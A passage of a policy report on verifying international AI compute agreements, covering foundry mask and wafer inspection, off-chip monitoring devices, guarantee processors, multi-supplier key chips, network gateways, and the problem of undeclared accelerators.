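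Resident inspectors could also look after the masks, which are much easier to check than the chips. A mask typically carries the pattern of one layer at four times its final size, and one set of several dozen masks can print thousands of wafers. They could compare each mask with the agreed pattern once, seal it in its case between uses, and check it again from time to time. Any duplicate masks would need the same treatment.

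Checking the masks might reveal changes that microscopes miss in a finished chip. A foundry normally needs a modified mask to alter the doping of only a few chosen transistors. Those transistors may look ordinary, but the openings in the mask would be in the wrong places.

Inspectors checking masks would face two difficulties. Engineers distort the pattern on a mask to compensate for the way light blurs small shapes, so it differs from the chip's layout. To check a mask, inspectors would have to work out how the agreed layout should look after these distortions, and the foundry may regard its distortion method as a trade secret. The foundry could also hide a false mask and use it when inspectors weren't watching.

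Suppose inspectors look for false masks by checking a random 5 percent of mask loadings, with one loading for each box of 25 wafers. A batch of 100,000 chips fills 67 boxes. The inspectors would catch a false mask about 97 percent of the time if the foundry used it for the whole batch, but only 5 percent of the time if the foundry used it for a single box, which holds 1,500 chips.

Aarne and Petrie's locked machines would do better, since a lock could check the mask every time. But only the lithography machines, which project the patterns, deal with a chip's design. A furnace or an etching machine treats the whole wafer alike, so a lock could hold it to a list of settings but not to a design. The Dutch company ASML, which makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, would probably have to help build the lock. Inspectors would also have to trust the software inside the machine, the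 same equipment authentication problem they faced with warhead instruments.

Baker considers inspecting the chip-making machines to verify that they give chips the right features. He sets the idea aside because it could be much harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips, with greater risks to the plant's secrets.

### What happens inside the wafer

An inspector standing in a modern chip plant all day would mostly see closed boxes travelling along ceiling rails. Each box docks at a machine, which draws in the wafers one by one and returns them minutes or hours later. Much of the work takes place in sealed vacuum chambers. The wafers look nearly the same afterwards, and the details that matter are much smaller than a wavelength of visible light, so a camera pointed at a wafer would record nothing useful.

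The machine follows a recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, gas flow and duration. When a machine implants doping atoms, for example, the recipe sets how many atoms it fires and how fast. Changing one number could make every transistor on the wafer slightly weaker, or make the wiring wear out after two years instead of ten. An inspector standing beside the machine might see nothing wrong. Even an inspector who could read the recipe would need to know the correct settings, which are among the foundry's most closely guarded secrets.

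The foundry's own engineers can't see what happens inside a wafer either, so between steps they use instruments to check the width of lines on some wafers and scan for defects, often by comparing each chip with its neighbours. Inspectors could ask for a copy of these measurements, as the planners at Rokkasho did with the signals from the plant operator's instruments. Comparing neighbours could reveal that the foundry had altered one chip on a wafer, but not that it had made the same change to every chip.

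Inspectors could go further and take their own images of each layer during manufacturing, while it is still on the surface. Photographing only the square millimetre that holds the root of trust would take the fast microscope described earlier about two minutes per layer on each chip. For the 60 chips on one wafer, that comes to two hours per layer, or a little over eight days for 100 layers. A batch of 100,000 chips fills 1,667 wafers and would take one microscope nearly 40 years, so 40 microscopes could do it in a year. The chips would remain usable afterwards.

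Imaging wafers with electron microscopes during production is the most direct way for inspectors at a plant to gather evidence about each chip, and it deserves more attention than the proposals give it. Baker's instruments on the machines, for example, would monitor only how much the machines produce. But imaging would greatly burden a working plant, and it would miss most changes in doping. Electron beams can damage the circuits under them. At the error rate of the 28-nanometre test, the images would contain about 12 million false alarms, and checking them at one minute each would take 100 reviewers a year. The inspectors would also have to bring microscopes that the host trusted not to leak its designs, and guard each wafer until the last layer was finished, because a later step could undo what they had confirmed.

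### Speed, secrets and third countries

If Votkinsk shipped fifty missiles a year, the inspectors had about a week for each. A very large chip plant may finish 100,000 wafers a month, or one every 26 seconds. Counting them would still be manageable, because packed 25 to a box they would fill about 930 boxes a week. That is roughly twice the number of vehicles that Soviet inspectors watched at Magna, and a machine could read the labels.

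Following what happened to the wafers would be much harder. A leading chip goes through about a thousand steps, so the same plant would carry out about 100 million steps a month, or nearly 40 every second. Keeping one person from each of two blocs on duty around the clock would take about ten people per plant, fewer than the 30 residents allowed at Votkinsk. Even two dozen plants would need only about 240. But two people on duty could not meaningfully watch a thousand kinds of step, so they would depend on records from the plant's own computers.

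Trade secrets are likely to cause more trouble than staffing. Baker lists precautions that made earlier inspections tolerable. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment and escort them everywhere, and under some agreements it covered the warheads on an opened missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. He also cites a 1998 IAEA report stating that no leak of safeguards information had been substantiated since 1970.

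These precautions suit an inspector who needs to learn one simple fact. Monitors at the missile portals were not allowed into the plant. Brazil could hide its centrifuges at Resende and inspectors could still account for the uranium, but a foundry that hid its lithography machines would be hiding the place where tampering might happen. A foundry's secrets also belong partly to its customers, who may be dozens of companies in several countries. Some plants, like the one in Malta, New York, make chips for the Pentagon, which would probably not welcome Chinese resident inspectors.

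The location of the plants complicates reciprocity. The United States and the Soviet Union each opened one of its own plants to the other. According to If Anyone Builds It, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. That small number would be convenient for inspectors, but Taiwan would have to admit foreigners to its most valuable factories under an agreement between two other governments, one of which claims the island as its territory.

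There are some precedents for such inspections. Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in five West European countries under the INF Treaty, after those countries had agreed to admit them. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in Taiwan, even though Taiwan is not a member. An international body would therefore be easier to accept than Chinese officials, and the company could insist on one. China might then ask why it should trust a plant whose main customers are American. If China made its own leading chips, Washington would have more reason to distrust the Chinese plant, since the Prover's government would have authority over the plant, its staff and the data centres.

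Finally, much of what matters to inspectors happens before anything reaches the plant. NVIDIA designs most AI chips and sends the layout to a foundry in another country as a computer file. Inspectors at the foundry can use the file's hash to confirm that it matches the layout that reviewers approved elsewhere. But if the approved layout contains a fault, an honest and closely watched plant will still print it on every wafer. In the earlier example of five bad chips, A and B would therefore get past any number of resident inspectors. The inspectors could do most to prevent chip C, which the foundry altered. Their records would help expose chip E, the substitute, but not chip D, which the Prover altered later.

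### The four premises

The premise that inspectors at missile and nuclear plants verify the numbers and kinds of items is right, with small corrections. The IAEA also checks whether a plant matches its plans, and in Iran it tracked centrifuge parts from the machines that made them. Baker's statement that there is no obvious analogue for verifying hardware is perhaps a little too strong, since the designers of instruments for inspecting warheads worked on that problem. But they worked with only a few simple devices, and no treaty has relied on the result to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

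Premise 2 holds in full only for devices that could defeat the scheme alone, as the sampling arithmetic showed. The draft by Scher and colleagues shows that an agreement can also avoid the question temporarily by sending people to watch the chips instead of relying on the chips' own reports.

Premise 3 is correct about the plant exit but less secure further inside, where inspectors could check masks and photograph layers before the next ones cover them. They would have to make these measurements, because merely watching the wafers go by would teach them little more than standing at the exit.

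Much of the precedent does not transfer, so Premise 4 follows. But inspectors stationed at chip plants would still be useful, because methods that cannot detect a hidden circuit are needed to show that the chips a laboratory opened came from the same production run as the chips in the data centre. Without that evidence, a clean laboratory result would apply only to the chips the laboratory had destroyed.

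## Counting most chips and certifying a few

The laboratory work and factory oversight described so far would be much cheaper if they covered fewer chips. Inspectors could, for example, count the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and certify only the simpler devices that monitor them. Most of the chips under a treaty would then need only the kind of verification already used at missile plants.

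Baker and colleagues give a good reason to keep records on a device separate from the accelerator. An accelerator that keeps its own records has to be both fast and trustworthy, and its designers usually put speed first. A flaw in its circuits is also permanent, and replacing 4 million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A separate device can be slow and simple, and its owner can replace it without replacing the accelerator.

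### Taps, meters and trusted clusters

The separate equipment comes in three kinds. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between accelerators or servers. Analog sensors record physical quantities, mainly the power the accelerators draw. A trusted cluster is a small group of computers, guarded by both sides, that analyses these recordings and reruns random pieces of the declared work.

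| Equipment | What it has to do correctly | Who supplies it | How the Prover protects its secrets | How the Verifier prevents tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Record a fair sample of the traffic | Preferably a supplier the Verifier trusts, using a design both sides have vetted | Scans the taps, takes some apart and limits what they can transmit | Seals them and inspects random ones |
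| Analog sensors | Report true readings | Same as for taps | Same as for taps | Same as for taps |
| Trusted cluster | Rerun and analyse the work honestly | The Verifier | Controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it | Guards and operates the computers |

The Verifier's own hardware is easier to secure because the Verifier can buy it from suppliers it trusts, which removes the most likely source of a deliberate backdoor. The Verifier can also run the same calculation on machines from several suppliers and compare the answers. Because the Verifier's staff operate the machines, the Prover has little chance to attach a probe or type in a secret trigger. The Prover still supplies the data that the cluster analyses, though, so a trigger could be hidden in that data.

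A trusted cluster also answers the objection that no state would let a rival's chips near its models. A trojan in the chips could steal a model, but it could not send it out if the Prover controls every cable, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

Rerunning the Prover's work is harder if it requires the same kind of accelerator the Prover used, which may come from a supplier the Verifier distrusts. The Prover could convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware. The Verifier could also imitate the Prover's accelerator in software, but one of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

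Tapping the links between individual accelerators would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine, because those links carry terabytes a second over proprietary connections. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, but tapping them reveals less. Either way, the Verifier needs unencrypted data or the key. It also needs a way to show that the traffic came only from the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

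### An account in chip-hours

Power meters are simpler, and inspectors could use them somewhat as nuclear inspectors use a material balance. The Verifier works out how many hours of accelerator time the Prover had available and checks that the declared work explains nearly all of it. In one version of the calculation,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

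Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the workload and the engineers' skill.

Suppose a site runs 100,000 accelerators for 30 days, which is 72 million chip-hours. The Verifier confirms enough declared work to account for all of those hours at 40 percent utilisation. If the Prover had reached 50 percent without disclosing it, the same work would have taken only 57.6 million chip-hours, leaving 20,000 accelerators free for a month of secret training. If the Verifier assumed 50 percent to be safe, an honest Prover that reached only 40 percent would appear to be hiding a fifth of its capacity.

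Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work, since a more efficient technique might change the power pattern. Even so, they think off-chip methods suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing. The tolerable share will probably shrink as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

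### The guarantee processor

In *Part II* of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a guarantee processor that would sit beside each accelerator, with both inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the strongest design, everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor. It would check the work on the spot and issue a signed certificate that the work followed the rules, so the Prover's data would never have to leave the building.

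The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its designers could publish it without revealing an accelerator company's secrets. Petrie and Aarne list three options for increasing trust that neither the design nor the factory has hidden a backdoor in it:

- **Open design and random scans.** Outsiders study the published design, and inspectors compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.
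- **Reprogrammable chips.** A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. Its regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot. The user can also load any of several equivalent configurations, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip will do what.
- **Several manufacturers.** Three processors from different makers run the same instructions, and the system acts on the answer that at least two of them give.

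The scans require the same delayering as before, although on a smaller chip. A trojan could still hide in an FPGA's fixed circuits, which load its configuration and move data. Voting fails if one state controls two of the three makers. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using more processors gives a saboteur more chances to disrupt the accelerator, since compromising one is enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a lone guarantee processor as easier to harden physically but a single point of failure.

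The guarantee processor simplifies certification but does not reduce the number of devices to certify. Every accelerator needs one, so a site with 100,000 accelerators would have 100,000 guarantee processors. Adding them to existing accelerators would be faster than waiting for new designs, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier. But somebody could divert accelerators before the processors were fitted, so the supply chain would need extra protection. An earlier proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on Yoshua Bengio's website, excluded factory inspections and the tracing of parts in transit.

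### Chips from rival suppliers

It may be possible to build a trustworthy device without knowing which of its chips are good. Mavroudis and colleagues did this for the chips that hold secret keys. Each chip in a group chooses its own secret number, and the full key is the sum of these numbers:

x = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ

No chip ever holds the group's private key, x. Each chip publishes a value computed from its own secret number by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and the published values add up to the group's public key. Before revealing its value, each chip must commit to it by sending the others a hash. Otherwise, a malicious chip could wait to see the others' values and choose its own to manipulate the group's key. The chips then sign messages together, each contributing part of the signature.

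Their security claim rests on an exact assumption, which is that at least one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if nobody can tell which one. Alternatively, every chip may be compromised, provided that the adversaries who control them do not all cooperate. Mavroudis and colleagues also trust the operator, who chooses the chips and sets up the device, and the developer, who must supply software without backdoors. If each of k suppliers independently has probability p of delivering a bad chip, then

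probability that the group is secure = 1 − pᵏ

If each supplier has a 10 percent chance of providing a bad chip, and those chances are independent, a group of three would be secure 99.9 percent of the time. But if there is a 1 percent chance that one piece of design software has corrupted all the chips, the group cannot be secure more than 99 percent of the time, however many chips it has.

The central assumption looks unusually plausible between rival states. If a device contains both an American chip and a Chinese chip, a forger needs the secrets of both, so Washington and Beijing would have to conspire against their own agreement. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about monitoring AI data centres, likewise starts from the premise that each state would trust its own chips, but it describes chips trusted by both sides as probably unattainable.

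The device would be less secure in practice than this suggests. It would spend years in the Prover's building, and the Prover would already know the secret in its own chip, so it would need to extract only one more. Mavroudis and colleagues used chips certified to a very high standard of tamper resistance, but a state has more resources than most thieves. One government might also have infiltrated the other's supplier, or both suppliers might use the same foundry. The two states would have to review the software and set up the device together, since neither would accept the other as the trusted operator.

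The method also protects only the key. A compromised computer connected to the device could not steal the key, but it could make the chips sign a false record with a valid signature. Either state could also make its own chip stop responding, which in a group of two would block every signature. The method does work in hardware for its intended purpose. The prototype had 120 chips on one circuit board, and combining them added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for signing and decryption.

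### Watching the other side's hardware

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world, to try to avoid needing any processor that both sides trust. They do this partly because a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique protects chip manufacturing well enough.

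In the gateway, a processor that the Verifier trusts computes hashes of the data and sends them to the Verifier. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the Prover a copy of everything sent, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Equipment that the Prover trusts controls when the hashes are sent, in case the Verifier's processor hides messages in the gaps between them. The Verifier uses another splitter to check that this equipment has not altered the hashes.

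Some fields in network traffic need random values, which either side could use to carry a message. To prevent this, each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them so that neither side can choose the result.

Later the Verifier picks hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the matching data for checking in a trusted cluster. If the Prover misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

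This replaces much of the certification with observation, but it leaves two important gaps. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it cannot directly detect the work itself. A Prover could also hide information in an AI model's ordinary answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, with 200,000 accelerators fully occupied, about 40 megabits a second could leak this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making the model's answers exactly reproducible would close most of this gap. The Verifier would also have to keep the Prover from tampering with the processor the Verifier relies on, and both sides would have to ensure that there was no other cable or radio link.

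### Older, slower chips

If inspectors have to certify a chip, one made on an older process would be easier. The Bochum team's blind test went much better on the 65-nanometre chip than on the 28-nanometre one. Infrared inspection also works better on older chips. By Huang's estimate, a typical logic gate on a 55-nanometre chip would be a little over one pixel tall and two pixels wide in his sharpest photographs, so a group of added gates might be visible.

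Such a chip would have to compute hashes as fast as data crosses a server-level link, which Baker and colleagues put at around 100 gigabytes a second. An Apple IIe would be far too slow, but computing hashes is easy to divide among many circuits. A common design for the SHA-256 hash function processes about one byte per clock cycle, so 200 copies running at 500 megahertz would handle 100 gigabytes a second. If each copy needs about 20,000 gates, the total is 4 million.

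At the density of the 65-nanometre Bochum chip, 4 million gates would cover about 13 square millimetres. If the chip had 25 layers, the fast microscope described earlier could photograph them all in about ten hours. At the false-alarm rate from the Bochum test, the lowest layer would produce about 42 falsely flagged images, compared with roughly 980 at the 28-nanometre rate.

Receiving the signal may be harder than hashing it, because circuits that read such fast links are difficult to build on old processes. If a newer chip received the signal, inspectors would have to certify that chip as well, since the old chip could hash only the data the newer one passed to it.

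Checking the accelerator's arithmetic as it happens would be much more demanding. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator. For a chip with 40 billion transistors, 1/192 is about 208 million transistors, or 52 million gates. At 65 nanometres, those gates would cover some 170 square millimetres and run more slowly than the block they were checking. It makes sense for an old chip to fingerprint the traffic and for the trusted cluster to redo samples of the arithmetic later.

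### What has been built

Some components work, but no complete system exists. By 2025 the guarantee-processor project had a prototype that measured an accelerator's power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reported measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 accelerator, made with sensors from Amodo Design. The recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving a finished model, which is a realistic way to cheat. But measuring current in a laboratory is much easier than doing so in a data centre whose owner may be tampering with the sensors.

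Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their gateway in software but had not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits. They cite faster versions of some components and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

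### One site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose these devices work and a Prover declares a site with 100,000 accelerators. The two sides install 1,000 devices, each of which monitors 100 accelerators and depends on one 65-nanometre chip like the one above.

| Task at the site | Kind of work | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the declared accelerators are present | Counting | 100,000 |
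| Confirm that every relevant cable and power feed passes a device | Checking the layout | Every connection |
| Confirm how fast the accelerators are | Certification of the shared design | A few chips |
| Confirm that the devices are untampered | Certification by sample, then seals | 1,000 installed |
| Confirm that the trusted cluster is honest | Certification by the Verifier | One cluster |

To hide a training run on 10,000 accelerators, the Prover would need to corrupt about 100 devices. The two sides could order 1,030 devices, choose 1,000 at random to install, and delayer the other 30. If a tenth of the devices were corrupted, they would have about a 96 percent chance of opening at least one corrupted device.

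The earlier sampling arithmetic showed that opening 30 accelerators would do nearly as well as opening 30 device chips, so the saving comes from each device chip being smaller. One fast microscope could photograph the 30 device chips in less than two weeks, but would need more than eight years for 30 accelerators. Reviewers would face around 1,300 false alarms from the device chips, compared with more than seven million from the accelerators.

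Smaller violations would still take a lot of work to rule out, since one bad device could hide 100 accelerators. For a 95 percent chance of keeping a single bad device out, the two sides would have to order 20,000 devices and destroy 19,000 of them, which would take about 22 microscope-years.

Some accelerators also need to be certified. If their designer understated their speed by 10 percent, the site would have extra capacity equal to roughly 11,000 accelerators, and the account in chip-hours would not show it. Delayering a few accelerators should expose the false figure.

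### When the devices are sound but the count is wrong

Even if every device is untampered and every record is true, a plant could make 110,000 accelerators and declare only 100,000. If the other 10,000 were in a warehouse with no monitoring devices, they could supply 7.2 million chip-hours of secret training in a month while the declared site's account still balanced. More certification would not help. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared computing resources outside the scope of their gateway.

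The devices could help catch extra accelerators within the site. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, and 5,000 more would add 3.5 megawatts, which power meters should detect. The meters would not detect the same 5,000 accelerators in a warehouse elsewhere.

A small error in a worldwide count would be enough to cause trouble. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100 accelerators in 2024, so losing track of 1 percent would mean 15,000 to 20,000 missing. Inspectors at a plant could in principle count new accelerators without error, but companies sold the existing ones without treaty records, and finding their present owners would be laborious.

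*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that an agreement must also name the types of chip it tracks. The study covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could be used to break the rules. If they could, a state might comply with every count and still have an unmonitored supply of computing power.
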